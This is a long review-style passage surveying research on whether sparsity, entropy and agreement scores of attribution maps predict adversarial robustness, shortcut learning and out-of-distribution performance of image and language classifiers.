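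A small example shows why total attribution matters. Suppose an image has four pixels, each with the value 1. One model outputs the value of the first pixel and another outputs the average of all four, so both outputs are 1. The Gini index of the gradients is 0.75 for the single-pixel model and 0 for the averaging model, yet an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.1 can reduce either output only to 0.9. A third model adds the first two pixels and subtracts the third, which also gives 1. Its Gini index is 0.25, so its gradients are sparser than the averaging model's, but the same attacker can reduce its output to 0.7. Its absolute gradients add up to 3, compared with 1 for each of the other models. The Gini index and entropy don't capture this difference because they use only each feature's share of the total.

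Chen, Dong and Xie (2023), in *Releasing Inequality Phenomena in L∞-Adversarial Training via Input Gradient Distillation*, come closest to a direct test in real networks. They trained networks adversarially while pushing the pattern of each network's gradients towards that of an ordinary network. Their method compares only the direction of the two sets of gradients, so it can change how the gradients are distributed over the pixels without changing their total much. The table gives the results for photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, with the method at its strongest setting.

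| Training | Gini index | L1 norm of gradients, relative to ordinary training | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.544 | 100% | 87.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 0.933 | 1.9% | 70.7% | 33.3% |
| Adversarial, with gradients matched to the ordinary network | 0.694 | 2.0% | 72.2% | 31.2% |

Matching the gradients removed more than half of the extra sparsity, but the network kept almost all of its robustness. The Gini index was somewhat informative, since accuracy under attack fell steadily as the researchers strengthened the matching and the index fell. But the first fall of 0.24 in the index lowered accuracy by only two percentage points, while the ordinary network, whose index is just 0.15 lower still, has no accuracy under attack. The L1 norm fits the results better because it is about 50 times as large in the ordinary network as in the other two.

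This experiment made robust networks less sparse. None of these studies reports the complementary experiment, which would make ordinary networks sparser without shrinking their total gradients and then attack them. The nearest is saliency-guided training, which masks features with small gradients and encourages the network to give a similar output without them (*Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features*, 2022). *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) found that this method improved resistance to three kinds of attack on MNIST. That supports the link between sparsity and robustness, but the method also directly trains the network to keep its output stable when pixels change, so the improvement may have come from that training rather than from sparser attributions.

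### When a few pixels carry the decision

Concentration can also be a weakness. *Inequality phenomenon in l∞-adversarial training, and its unrealized threats* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that a few features dominate the predictions of adversarially trained models. The models failed easily when the researchers added noise to those features or covered them up.

The four-pixel example shows the same pattern. Covering the first pixel reduces the single-pixel model's output from 1 to 0, but the averaging model's only to 0.75. If independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to every pixel, the standard deviation of the output is 0.1 for the single-pixel model and 0.05 for the averaging model. The sparser model is therefore less resistant to both disturbances, although the two models are equally resistant to the worst small change.

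Chen and colleagues observed this trade-off in their networks too. On the ImageNet photographs, noise on the most important pixels made the adversarially trained network wrong about 70 per cent of the time. Matching its gradients to those of an ordinary network reduced this to about 10 per cent. Matching also reduced the error rate on images with important regions covered, from 41 to 24 per cent. On a standard set of noisy photographs, where the noise did not target important pixels, it reduced the error rate by up to 21 percentage points. On this evidence, a developer who expects poor scanners or partly covered images might prefer the network with the lower Gini index.

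That rule is not reliable either. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the adversarially trained networks had a higher Gini index than the ordinary network but were more resistant to noise on important pixels. Chen and colleagues conclude that a higher index does not necessarily mean less resistance to such noise, and suggest that image resolution affects the relationship.

### Small perturbations and unfamiliar data

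Resistance to tiny changes is different from accuracy at a new hospital. An attacker limited to small changes cannot remove a bright metal token from an X-ray, so adversarial training does little to stop a classifier from using it. The bound in *Concise Explanations* makes this more precise for one-layer models. Adversarial training suppresses features whose association with the label is weak compared with ε, whether or not they are medically relevant. It therefore keeps a clear token that predicts the label well but might suppress a faint haze in the lungs. Training could make classifier B sparser and more robust to small changes while also making it more dependent on the token, in line with Moayeri and colleagues' result for linear models.

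The same bound implies the opposite for a diffuse shortcut. If the hospital leaves only a faint trace in each pixel, adversarial training may suppress the trace and help the classifier at a new hospital. Whether a rise in sparsity is a good sign therefore depends on how strong the shortcut is relative to the proper evidence, which the developer does not know.

### Measurements on robust versions of CLIP

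The effect of adversarial training on a sparsity score also depends on the attribution method and the scale of the map. In *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP*, Bok, Waseda and colleagues (2026) compared CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, with four adversarially trained variants. They used brain scans of people looking at pictures to predict the model's internal representation of each picture. They made attribution maps by covering patches of the picture and measuring how much the match between its representation and the brain-based prediction fell. The maps therefore describe CLIP together with the brain decoder, not a classifier's decision.

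At full resolution, the scores barely differed between standard CLIP and the robust variants. For the first volunteer, average entropy was 0.991 of its maximum with standard CLIP and 0.987 to 0.989 with the variants. Values this high correspond to an even spread over roughly nine-tenths of the map. The Gini index averaged 0.233 for standard CLIP and 0.236 to 0.265 for the variants. It ranged from 0.08 to 0.42 between pictures for standard CLIP alone. For the second volunteer, one robust variant had a slightly lower average Gini index than standard CLIP (0.232 against 0.235).

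These differences are much smaller than the jump from 0.544 to 0.933 that Chen and colleagues measured with plain gradients. Part of the gap probably comes from the method used on CLIP, which smooths the maps by using patches up to 65 pixels wide and adding up the results for several sizes. Although the scores were similar, the important pixels were in very different places, and the top 1 per cent for standard CLIP and for each robust variant had an average IoU below 0.1.

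The models' scores did separate when the researchers coarsened the maps by keeping only the largest value in each block of pixels. As the blocks grew, entropy stayed fairly stable for standard CLIP but fell for the robust variants. The Gini index diverged too, and averaging within blocks gave a similar contrast. Chen and colleagues also computed a Gini index for blocks, after adding up the attributions in each. It was 0.328 for their ordinary ImageNet network and 0.565 for the adversarially trained one. It was still 0.532 after the gradient matching that had sharply cut the pixel-level index, because the important pixels had become more numerous but still clustered in a few regions. In both studies, scores for regions distinguished robust training more clearly than scores for pixels, though each study covers only a handful of models.

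Standard CLIP appeared to give more importance to the background in some pictures, but Bok and colleagues found no clear statistical evidence of this across the data, partly because the photographs contain several objects. They interpret the maps as showing that the models use different features, not that standard CLIP uses spurious ones.

### Salience entropy for detectors of synthetic faces

*Explain To Me* (Crum, Tinsley and colleagues, 2023) proposes using entropy to choose between models of similar accuracy. It suggests that an accurate model with unfocused salience maps may have learned to rely on accidental features of its training data. Its measure, salience entropy, is the entropy of a Grad-CAM map divided by its maximum. This is computed on the map's original 7 by 7 grid, since enlarging the map to the size of the image adds no information.

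They tested the score on DenseNet and ResNet networks that distinguish photographs of real faces from synthetic ones. The networks had either ordinary training, which used only the labels, or human-guided training, which also penalised differences between the network's map and the regions people had marked. The test set contained 4,000 real faces and 4,000 synthetic faces from four image generators. In the table, an AUROC of 0.5 would be chance.

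| Network | Training | Salience entropy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Human-guided | 0.813 | 0.68 |
| ResNet | Human-guided | 0.859 | 0.63 |
| ResNet | Ordinary | 0.875 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet | Ordinary | 0.894 | 0.68 |

Human guidance lowered entropy in both designs, but lower entropy did not consistently accompany better detection. The DenseNet with the most diffuse maps tied for the best AUROC, and the gap in entropy was largest between the two DenseNets, which had the same AUROC. Crum and colleagues regard such ties as a reason to use their measures, which can separate models that AUROC cannot. But to justify choosing the more focused DenseNet, one would need to show that it does better on another set of faces.

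They also blurred the regions that the maps highlighted. The AUROC of the DenseNets fell from 0.68 to 0.44 with ordinary training and to 0.52 with human guidance. The AUROC of the ResNets fell less, and the human-guided ResNet performed about as well as before. Its output apparently did not depend much on the regions its maps highlighted, so the entropy of those maps is weak evidence about how it works.

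Piland, Czajka and Sweet (2023), in *Improving Model's Focus Improves Performance of Deep Learning-Based Synthetic Face Detectors*, tested entropy on unfamiliar data. They trained DenseNets on 1,821 faces and tested them on 700,000. The real test faces came from different collections than the training faces, and the synthetic ones came from six generators, only one of which had supplied training images. Their maps had 49 cells too, and they measured entropy in nats without dividing it by the maximum of 3.89. With ordinary training, entropy was about 3.65, equivalent to an even spread over 38 cells. The regions that people marked had an average entropy of 3.0, equivalent to about 20 cells.

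The researchers then made entropy part of the training objective in several ways and trained ten networks with each.

| Training | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.561 |
| Match the regions that people marked | 0.636 |
| Match only the average entropy of those regions | 0.710 |
| Reduce entropy, with a gentler penalty | 0.731 |
| Reduce entropy as far as possible | 0.758 |
| Gentler penalty and match the marked regions | 0.775 |

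The best evidence in favour of concentration comes from the networks trained to match only the entropy of the human annotations. Their training didn't specify which regions to focus on, yet they did better on mostly unfamiliar generators than networks trained to match the marked regions themselves. So on this task, the degree of focus mattered separately from its location.

This result does not show that a developer can rank finished models by entropy. Entropy differed mainly between training methods, and each method may have changed the networks in other ways, so the trend does not establish that the more focused networks generalise better among those trained the same way. Piland and colleagues found the best results at an entropy between 2.0 and 2.5 nats, equivalent to about 7 to 12 of the 49 cells, rather than at the lowest values. Only the most aggressive method produced networks below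 2.0, and their AUROC was generally lower and varied more between runs. The researchers expect the best value to depend on the model and the data, so a developer with a different detector would not know in advance whether an entropy of 1.8 was too low.

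## Agreement with human-marked evidence as a test for shortcuts

Agreement scores, unlike scores of spread and sparsity, depend on where the attribution falls. Bang and colleagues make the clearest case for reporting such a score alongside accuracy. Their score, explanation alignment, averages over a test set the overlap between saliency maps and human-marked rationales, measured by IoU or the pointing game.

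Developers can keep the cost of rationales down by deriving them from existing data. The MIT group used the boxes around objects in ImageNet, the corners of the mouth in a collection of celebrity faces, and the white pixels of handwritten digits. The main attraction of testing against rationales is that a developer who knows what the right evidence is doesn't need to know which shortcut to suspect.

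### A coloured square beside a digit

The simplest experiment used MNIST digits with a small coloured square in the top left corner. In one version of the data, the colour identified the digit (red for 0, orange for 1, and so on), and in the other the colours were random. Bang and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on each version and explained both with plain gradients.

| Measure | Trained with random colours | Trained with matching colours |
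|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when colours match the digits | 98.1% | 99.6% |
| Accuracy when colours are random | 98.1% | 46.1% |
| Top pixel on the digit | 69.9% | 4.8% |
| Top pixel on the square | 0.0% | 93.7% |
| Average IoU with the digit | 0.294 | 0.087 |

On test images with matching colours, the network that uses the shortcut is slightly more accurate, but the other network has clearly better agreement scores. A developer could have used those scores to rank the networks correctly without suspecting the square or building the version with random colours.

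However, the pointing-game score is a poor measure of how much a network depends on the digit. A network that used only the colour would get about 10 per cent right when the colours are random. The network with the shortcut got 46.1 per cent, so it had also learned a good deal about the digits, although its top pixel almost never lay on them. The network without the shortcut scored well below 100 per cent on the pointing game. The gap between the two networks' pointing-game scores is informative, but neither score is much use alone.

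### Smiles and hair colour

In a second experiment, the task was to detect smiles in photographs of faces, and the shortcut was hair colour. In the biased training set, black hair went with smiling and blond hair with not smiling, at a ratio of 100 to 1. Bang and colleagues trained one network on this set and another on data with equal proportions. The biased test set had the same pattern as the biased training set, but at 10 to 1.

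The biased network was again more accurate on the biased test set, at 93.6 per cent against 91.8 for the balanced network. Its accuracy fell to 66.2 per cent on balanced images, and to 15 and 47 per cent on the two rare combinations of hair and expression. Its Grad-CAM maps never peaked in the mouth region, whereas the balanced network's did in 26.3 per cent of images.

That is a low score for a network with no known fault. Its maps also highlighted cheeks and eyes, which change when a person smiles, so the mouth alone was too narrow a rationale. The group then trained three networks on the balanced data, each with 92 or 93 per cent accuracy. The maps peaked on the mouth in 84 per cent of images for one network, 39 per cent for another and 0.2 per cent for the third, which relied mostly on the nose.

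The third network learned from balanced data, yet its score is practically the same as the biased network's. (The comparison is approximate because the outlines of the mouth came from different annotations.) A developer who marked only the mouth could not have told an unusual but sound strategy from a shortcut. Marking the whole face would solve that problem, since all three networks' maps peaked on skin in more than 99 per cent of images. But the biased network's maps often highlighted the eyebrows, which are part of the face, as well as the hair. If eyebrow colour indicates hair colour, some use of the shortcut would still count as agreement with the marked evidence.

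The best strategy also depends on where the model will be used. Bang and colleagues point out that if people will be wearing masks, a network that doesn't need the mouth is the better choice.

### Alignment across 195 ImageNet models

Both experiments compare opposite extremes, a network with a strong planted shortcut and one with that shortcut removed. The models developers choose between differ less clearly, so Bang and colleagues scored 195 published ImageNet classifiers with 1 to 200 million parameters and accuracies spanning more than 25 percentage points.

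IoU and the pointing game ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so the choice of overlap measure had little effect on the ranking. The attribution method mattered far more, as described earlier, and so did architecture, with transformers scoring lower than convolutional networks.

Accuracy predicted alignment poorly. Two convolutional networks with 82 and 81 per cent accuracy had Grad-CAM maps that peaked inside the object's box in 68 and 89 per cent of images, respectively. With plain gradients, a small network with 63 per cent accuracy scored 78 per cent on the pointing game, while a large one with 85 per cent accuracy scored 45 per cent. The small network's higher score may be weak evidence about its reasoning. The researchers suspect it did well because ImageNet's boxes tend to be large, so even an unfocused map often falls inside them.

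The group also tested how well the models transferred to new data by fitting a simple classifier to each model's internal features, using one example of each class in CIFAR-100. Alignment did not correlate with performance on this test, although models with high alignment should have done better if they had learned more general ways of recognising objects.

Bang and colleagues suggest that alignment may reveal differences in behaviour without predicting generalisation, or that it may not matter for CIFAR-100, whose images typically show a single object. The test was also indirect, since it replaced each model's own classifier with a new one. It measured how useful the features were for another task, not whether the original model would fail when a shortcut stopped working. Still, this was the only part of the study that compared alignment with performance on unfamiliar data across many ordinary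 models, and it found no relationship.

### Shortcuts that an agreement score misses

An agreement score can fall only if the shortcut takes attribution away from the rationale. If one hospital's scanner makes every image slightly brighter, a classifier that measures brightness in the middle of the lungs would get an excellent score. Clark and colleagues' experiment, in which the shortcut was the lightness of the whole photograph, shows how damaging such a cue can be.

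The same problem arises when a shortcut is a property of the right object. Bang and colleagues describe a model that recognises apples only by their colour, because every apple in its training data is red. All its attribution falls on the apple, but the model would fail on a green one. A map of important pixels does not show whether a pixel matters because of its colour, its texture or the shape it belongs to.

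Some methods try to separate these properties. *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models* (2020) computes a separate map for each of several colours. For a traffic sign with a white arrow, the maps suggested that the model depended on the arrow's shape and on the blue near the sign's edge. An ordinary saliency map could highlight both areas without showing whether shape or colour mattered in each. The method was less informative for ImageNet photographs, where many of the maps hardly differed between colours. Someone still has to decide whether a colour, such as the sign's blue, is a legitimate reason for the model's prediction.

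People who read saliency maps can also overlook features such as colour and background. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps named parts such as legs and tails as important to the classifier more often than participants who did not, and named colour and background less often. The study suggests showing measures of the whole image, such as contrast or brightness, beside the map.

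### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The most influential doubts about using explanations to test for shortcuts come from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They asked whether an engineer who doesn't know that a finished model relies on a hospital tag could discover this from explanations.

They worked with X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to detect arthritis) and photographs of dogs. They planted one of three cues in a single class of the training data: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. To check whether a network used the cue, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the prediction switched to the class with the cue. They called a network spurious if the prediction switched more than 85 per cent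 of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10 per cent for every cue.

For images with a tag, the ideal explanation of a spurious network would put all the attribution on the tag. The researchers measured how closely the actual attribution maps resembled this ideal, on a scale where 1 means identical and two random images score close to 0. The table shows the results for two of their four attribution methods.

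| Task | Gradients, spurious network | Gradients, normal network | Integrated gradients, spurious network | Integrated gradients, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee arthritis | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

The maps highlighted the tag whether or not a network relied on it. For dog breeds, plain gradients matched the ideal shortcut explanation more closely for the normal network than for the spurious one. This agrees with Clark and colleagues' later finding that attribution largely follows whatever stands out in an image. With the blurred background, all the methods did poorly at revealing the shortcut, even though the researchers knew what it was.

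To simulate an unknown shortcut, Adebayo and colleagues generated explanation maps for images without the cue and compared the maps from spurious and normal networks. The similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42 for three of the methods and between 0.64 and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. They concluded that an engineer would not notice the shortcut from the maps. The lower figures are hard to interpret. They indicate only weak similarity by the researchers' rule of thumb, but two normal networks could also give different maps, so a difference alone does not show that a network uses a shortcut.

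Results with human readers were no more encouraging. In an earlier experiment from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a network. They were right 52 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some participants saw saliency maps, some saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, and others saw scores from TCAV, a method that measures how sensitive the output is to a user-defined concept. A control group saw only predictions.

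Among participants who received no warning about shortcuts, the median rating of the spurious classifier was 4 in the control group and 3 with any of the explanations. The explanations made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the classifier. Among those who had received a warning, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median of 2. The median with saliency maps was still 3.

These results are compatible with explanation alignment's success on the coloured squares. The square was present in every image that the MIT group explained, so it could draw attribution away from the digit even though nobody had named it. In the simulation of an unknown shortcut, the tag was absent from the images, so no map could highlight it. An agreement score can reveal an unnamed shortcut if the test images contain it and it lies outside the rationale. The false alarms remain a problem, because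 a prominent tag may lower the score of a model that does not use it. Comparing several models on the same images helps, as it did with the watermarks.

### Hidden information in saliency maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objecting that the similarity measures could not detect a useless explanation method. In a simple test, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the measure for known shortcuts, where a perfect method scores 1.

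They replaced the human reader with a classifier trained to predict from a single saliency map whether the network behind it used a shortcut. For each kind of cue, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it. They trained the classifier on maps from 70 networks in each group and tested it on maps from the remaining 30. Chance accuracy was 50 per cent.

With integrated gradients on dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, the classifier was right 80 per cent of the time when the cue was a small square, 83 per cent when it was a stripe and 72 per cent when it was noise spread over the whole image. On 3dshapes, a set of rendered three-dimensional objects, it was right at least 98 per cent of the time for each cue. It was just as accurate on 3dshapes images that had no cue and belonged to classes the shortcut did not affect, although a person could see nothing unusual in the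 maps for those images.

Saliency maps can therefore contain evidence of a shortcut, even a diffuse one, that people would miss if they inspected the maps or measured their overlap with a rationale. But Cardozo and colleagues needed 70 networks with a particular shortcut to train each classifier. A developer who can produce those networks already knows what the shortcut is, so the result does not show how to find a shortcut nobody suspects.

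### Naming the attribute but not its location

More recent methods need less prior knowledge, though each still needs some. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduced OSCAR, which requires the developer to name an attribute that might serve as a shortcut, such as the patient's sex, but not to say which pixels reveal it. This suits medical images, where networks can often detect a patient's sex even when doctors cannot say how.

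The method compares the model under test with two others. One predicts the attribute itself, and its maps show where the attribute is visible. The other is a reference model for the original task, trained on data in which the attribute and the label are balanced. OSCAR divides the images into regions, ranks the regions by their average attribution in each image, and takes the median rank of each region over the test set. It then removes from the rankings of the test model and the attribute model whatever the reference model's ranking can account for, and correlates the remainders:

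ρ = correlation(remainder for the test model, remainder for the attribute model)

A high value means that the test model gives more importance than the reference does to the regions that reveal the attribute. The score works like an agreement score, except that it measures overlap with the evidence for the shortcut instead of the evidence for the right answer.

Achara and colleagues trained models on heavily biased data. In the face and chest X-ray data, each of the two rare groups had only 25 of the 10,000 images. The correlation was 0.85 to 0.97 for hair colour and gender in photographs of faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for fluid around the lungs and sex in the X-rays, and 0.89 for Alzheimer's disease and sex in brain scans. As they made the training data more balanced, the correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces. They suggest that the correlation changes sign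 when the cue is localised and only falls towards zero when the cue is diffuse, but they are not certain.

They also tested whether a simple probe could read the attribute from the models' internal features. For one type of network trained on the faces, the probe's AUROC was 0.982 when the training data was most biased and 0.972 when it was balanced. The probe could read the attribute almost equally well from both models, although only the biased one relied on it heavily.

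Knowing the location of a shortcut can help repair a model. The researchers reduced the weight of the suspect regions at prediction time, without retraining the model. On the faces, this raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 20.8 to 74.8 per cent with one type of network and from 17.2 to 38.0 per cent with another. On the X-rays, the first type improved only from 25.9 to 30.3 per cent and the second got slightly worse. The researchers suspect the method had no clear target there because the fluid appears in different places in different patients.

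OSCAR depends on good attributions and on images that line up with one another. It also needs data labelled for the attribute, with enough examples of each combination to train the reference model. A developer who has such data can measure accuracy in each group, which also exposed the biased models in these experiments. OSCAR mainly adds the location of the shortcut.

### Looking for unusual predictions

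*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes counterfactual modality attribution, which requires neither a rationale nor the name of the shortcut. It applies to classifiers that take an image and a text, such as an X-ray and a report. For each input, the method searches for small edits to the image and the text that change the prediction. It then restores the original image and text separately to measure how much each contributes. If the balance between them is unusual compared with a reference set of inputs, the method flags the prediction for review, and the edits show the reviewer what to inspect.

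The researchers planted shortcuts in the data and gave the method no information about their location. In images of digits, a marker in the corner indicated the digit 0, and in other inputs a line of text indicated the class. In chest X-rays, a hospital marker indicated an abnormal result. The method separated predictions that followed a shortcut from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.987 for the digits and 1.000 for the X-rays. InterSHAP, an existing method, did about as well (0.985 and 1.000) but does not locate the shortcut. The new method's edits overlapped the planted image markers with an IoU of 0.97 and 0.84, compared with at most 0.56 and 0.15 for the other methods.

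The test was small, with at most 15 inputs of each kind for the digits and 10 for the X-rays, and the shortcuts were rare. Each digit shortcut appeared in 2 per cent of the inputs, and the hospital marker appeared in 6 per cent of the X-ray studies. The method depends on this rarity because it looks for departures from the model's usual behaviour. Hasić and colleagues warn that a common shortcut may look typical and go undetected. The metal token from the pneumonia example is probably one such shortcut, since it appears on every image from one of the two hospitals.

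### Hiding concepts from a list

*Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) starts with a list of concepts that the user supplies in words, such as "smiling" or "blond hair". A model that matches images with text finds the 50 images that best show each concept, and the patches in which it appears. The method then hides those patches and measures how far the output of the model under test falls. It can identify a shortcut by name if the shortcut is on the list. For example, ties in images pushed nine of the ten captioning models tested towards words for men.

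Tokas and colleagues checked the attributions against the effect of hiding the concepts with separately produced outlines. The rank correlation was between 0.42 and 0.62 for faces and between 0.26 and 0.34 for everyday scenes. The best competing method reached 0.32 for faces and 0.21 for scenes. The comparison may favour Hide and Seek because the reference values also came from hiding parts of images.

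The researchers addressed this concern by testing a shortcut that was not on the list. They added a block of colour to between 0 and 100 per cent of the training images, with a different colour for each class, and trained a network at each of eleven rates. The more a network's accuracy depended on the block, the less attribution the listed concepts received on average. The correlation was 0.85 for faces and 0.82 for scenes. The competing methods gave inconsistent results.

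A fall in attribution to all the legitimate concepts can therefore signal a shortcut without identifying it, much as a low agreement score does. The developer in this experiment had a series of networks to compare, but someone with only one would not know how much attribution to expect. The method also works only for concepts it can hide, and Tokas and colleagues say it cannot hide lighting. This test would therefore also miss a classifier that depends on the brightness of the whole image.

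## Ranking models by how they will behave on unfamiliar data

A developer choosing among several models that pass the same test needs a score that predicts how they will rank on unfamiliar data, and does so better than simpler measurements.

### What a fair test requires

A fair test of a score needs many models. Three models can be ordered in only six ways, so a worthless score has a one in six chance of ranking them perfectly. Researchers also need to measure each model on out-of-distribution data. They need to check the score on models that weren't used to design it, because someone who tries twenty formulas on the same few models will probably find one that works by luck.

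The score should also predict better than measures that are easier to obtain. The easiest is in-distribution accuracy, which the developer already knows. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) note in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that earlier studies often found a positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. On data where this correlation holds, a score can appear to predict robustness when it only tracks in-distribution accuracy.

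In-distribution accuracy can also be a misleading guide to out-of-distribution accuracy. Teney and colleagues started with ten networks that detect tumours in tissue images. They retrained the last layer of each with different random seeds and for different lengths of time, which produced 1,000 models. Among models from the same network, higher in-distribution accuracy usually went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. This pattern was much clearer in a second set of models, trained to depend on different features from one another. But it disappeared when the researchers pooled the first set across all ten networks and kept only the models trained longest. Those models had nearly the same in-distribution accuracy, while their out-of-distribution accuracy varied widely. Whether a measure appears to predict out-of-distribution accuracy can therefore depend on which models researchers include.

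Another alternative that takes little work is to label a few examples from the new setting and count how many each model gets right. This measures the behaviour of interest directly, but the result is noisy.

### Ten examples from a new domain

*Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples* (Singhal, Forristal and colleagues, 2022) compares attribution scores with that second baseline. It considers a developer who has several language models with similar in-distribution performance and ten labelled examples from a new domain. The developer wants to know which of any two models will do better in that domain.

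The method starts with a guess about how the models might fail. One of the tasks was entailment, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut is to answer yes whenever the second sentence appears word for word inside the first. For example, "The judge behind the lawyer slept" contains "the lawyer slept" but does not imply it. The researchers turned each suspected shortcut into a factor, a simple function of the attributions that should be high when a model uses the shortcut. The factor for this one compares the attributions of the shared words in the two sentences. A model's score is the average over the ten examples:

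F = (1/10) Σ f(example j, attributions for example j)

The model with the higher score gets the lower rank. Factors do not use the labels, although the accuracy baseline does.

The researchers needed models whose weaknesses differed in degree, so they trained some further on small amounts of data from the new domain. This produced four versions of one paraphrase model, with accuracies there of 35, 69, 83 and 91 per cent. They then drew hundreds of random sets of ten examples and counted how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly, which guessing would do half the time.

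The first test used artificial data. In the training sentences, a grammatical feature, such as an adjective, always appeared with the word "the", so a model could learn either cue. In the new domain, the two cues pointed to different answers. The factor measured attribution near the grammatical feature. With LIME attributions, it ranked pairs of models correctly 92.8, 94.9 and 93.5 per cent of the time for three features, while ranking by accuracy on ten examples was correct 90.9, 94.5 and 89.9 per cent of the time. With integrated gradients, the factor did worse than accuracy for all three.

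The factor helped most when two models performed almost equally well. One pair had accuracies of 95 and 98 per cent in the new domain. Ranking them on ten examples gave the right order only 58 per cent of the time, while ranking them by the factor always did. However, to design the factor, the researchers needed to know almost exactly how the data had been built, which they acknowledge is a generous assumption.

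The researchers also used two established datasets. PAWS contains pairs of questions that differ only in the order of some words. For example, one question asks whether good people become bad, and the other asks whether bad people become good. A model that only checks for shared words will call them paraphrases. HANS tests shortcuts for judging entailment. Its subsequence set tests the shortcut of assuming that a sentence entails any statement that appears in it word for word. Its constituent set covers clauses that a word such as "unless" makes hypothetical. The table shows the percentage of model pairs that each method ranked correctly.

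| Method | PAWS | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Best factor designed for the shortcut, SHAP | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Same factor, LIME | 98.2 | 88.5 | 79.4 |
| Same factor, integrated gradients | 85.6 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| Factors not designed for the shortcut, SHAP | 56.6–74.3 | 50.4–69.2 | 50.6–75.2 |

With SHAP, the designed factors beat accuracy on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 5.5 percentage points. These margins are probably too high, because the researchers had picked SHAP for performing best in this same setting. With LIME, only the PAWS factor beat accuracy, and with integrated gradients, none did.

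Knowing the shortcut also did not guarantee a good formula. The PAWS factor in the table averages the attribution over all the swapped words. Another factor for the same shortcut compares only the largest attributions of those words in each question, and with SHAP it was right 76.2 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a few examples is a surprisingly strong baseline, especially for a developer who doesn't know how the new domain differs. They suggest using factors alongside accuracy, or reusing a factor that has already ranked other models well in the same domain.

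Another of their baselines shows that a score can be informative but rank models in reverse. When they ranked the PAWS models by the models' confidence in their answers, the order was right only 9.2 per cent of the time, because the more confident model was almost always the worse one. Reversing the ranking would have made it about as good as the best factor, but a developer would have had to know the models' real performance to see that it needed reversing.

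### When the models have different architectures

The factors had the same problem when Singhal and colleagues compared models with different architectures. The table covers four models on PAWS: two versions of RoBERTa (69.7 and 82.9 per cent accuracy), ELECTRA (80.5) and DeBERTa (71.8). It shows the percentage of the time that each method ranked the better model first. The total-attribution factor compares the sums of the attributions in the two questions.

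| Better model | Worse model | Accuracy on ten examples | Shared-word factor | Total-attribution factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | Weaker RoBERTa | 77.4 | 0 | 99.8 |
| DeBERTa | Weaker RoBERTa | 54.6 | 0 | 100 |
| Stronger RoBERTa | ELECTRA | 55.2 | 99.6 | 0 |
| Stronger RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 67.2 | 99.6 | 0 |

The shared-word factor almost always ranked RoBERTa first, whether or not it was the better model, and the total-attribution factor almost always ranked it last. Both factors distinguished the architectures very reliably but did not predict which model would perform better.

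A simplified formula shows how this can happen:

factor = typical level for the architecture + k × reliance on the shortcut

Comparing two versions of the same architecture cancels out the first term, so the difference reflects reliance on the shortcut. The first term can differ by more than the second between architectures. Singhal and colleagues similarly describe a factor as a signature of the model's feature space. Further training on the new domain changes this signature in a regular way, but different architectures start with different signatures.

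A factor that gives the same answer for every set of ten examples may therefore look trustworthy and still be wrong every time. Averages can also hide such errors. Across the datasets, the total-attribution factor correctly ranked pairs of models with different architectures 83.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.0 per cent for accuracy. But each dataset had only three such pairs, so a factor could easily do well by luck.

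### Attention patterns in small transformers

Li and colleagues tested a much larger population, the 270 small transformers trained on strings of brackets. The models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All of them classified at least 99 per cent of in-distribution strings correctly, so in-distribution accuracy could not predict whether a model would apply the nesting rule or the equal-count rule where the two disagree. They disagree on strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested.

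The forecast depends on where a model's attention heads focus when it reaches the end of a string. A position violates the nesting rule if, counting from the left, more brackets have closed than opened by that point, as at the third position of "())(". A head tracks violations if it gives every violation more attention than every other position, or if it gives every violation less. The researchers called a head hierarchical if it did this on at least 80 per cent of the in-distribution strings that contained both violations and other positions. They predicted that a model with at least one such head would apply the nesting rule.

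Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96 per cent of those with a hierarchical head followed the nesting rule on most of the new strings. The method found 68 per cent of the models that did so. One-layer models had no hierarchical heads and never learned the nesting rule.

Li and colleagues also tested predictions on held-out models and compared them with a simple baseline that used the model's depth, width and weight decay. They added a predictor that used five general attention statistics, such as the largest weight, without reference to the nesting rule. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether a model belongs to the group that follows the nesting rule.

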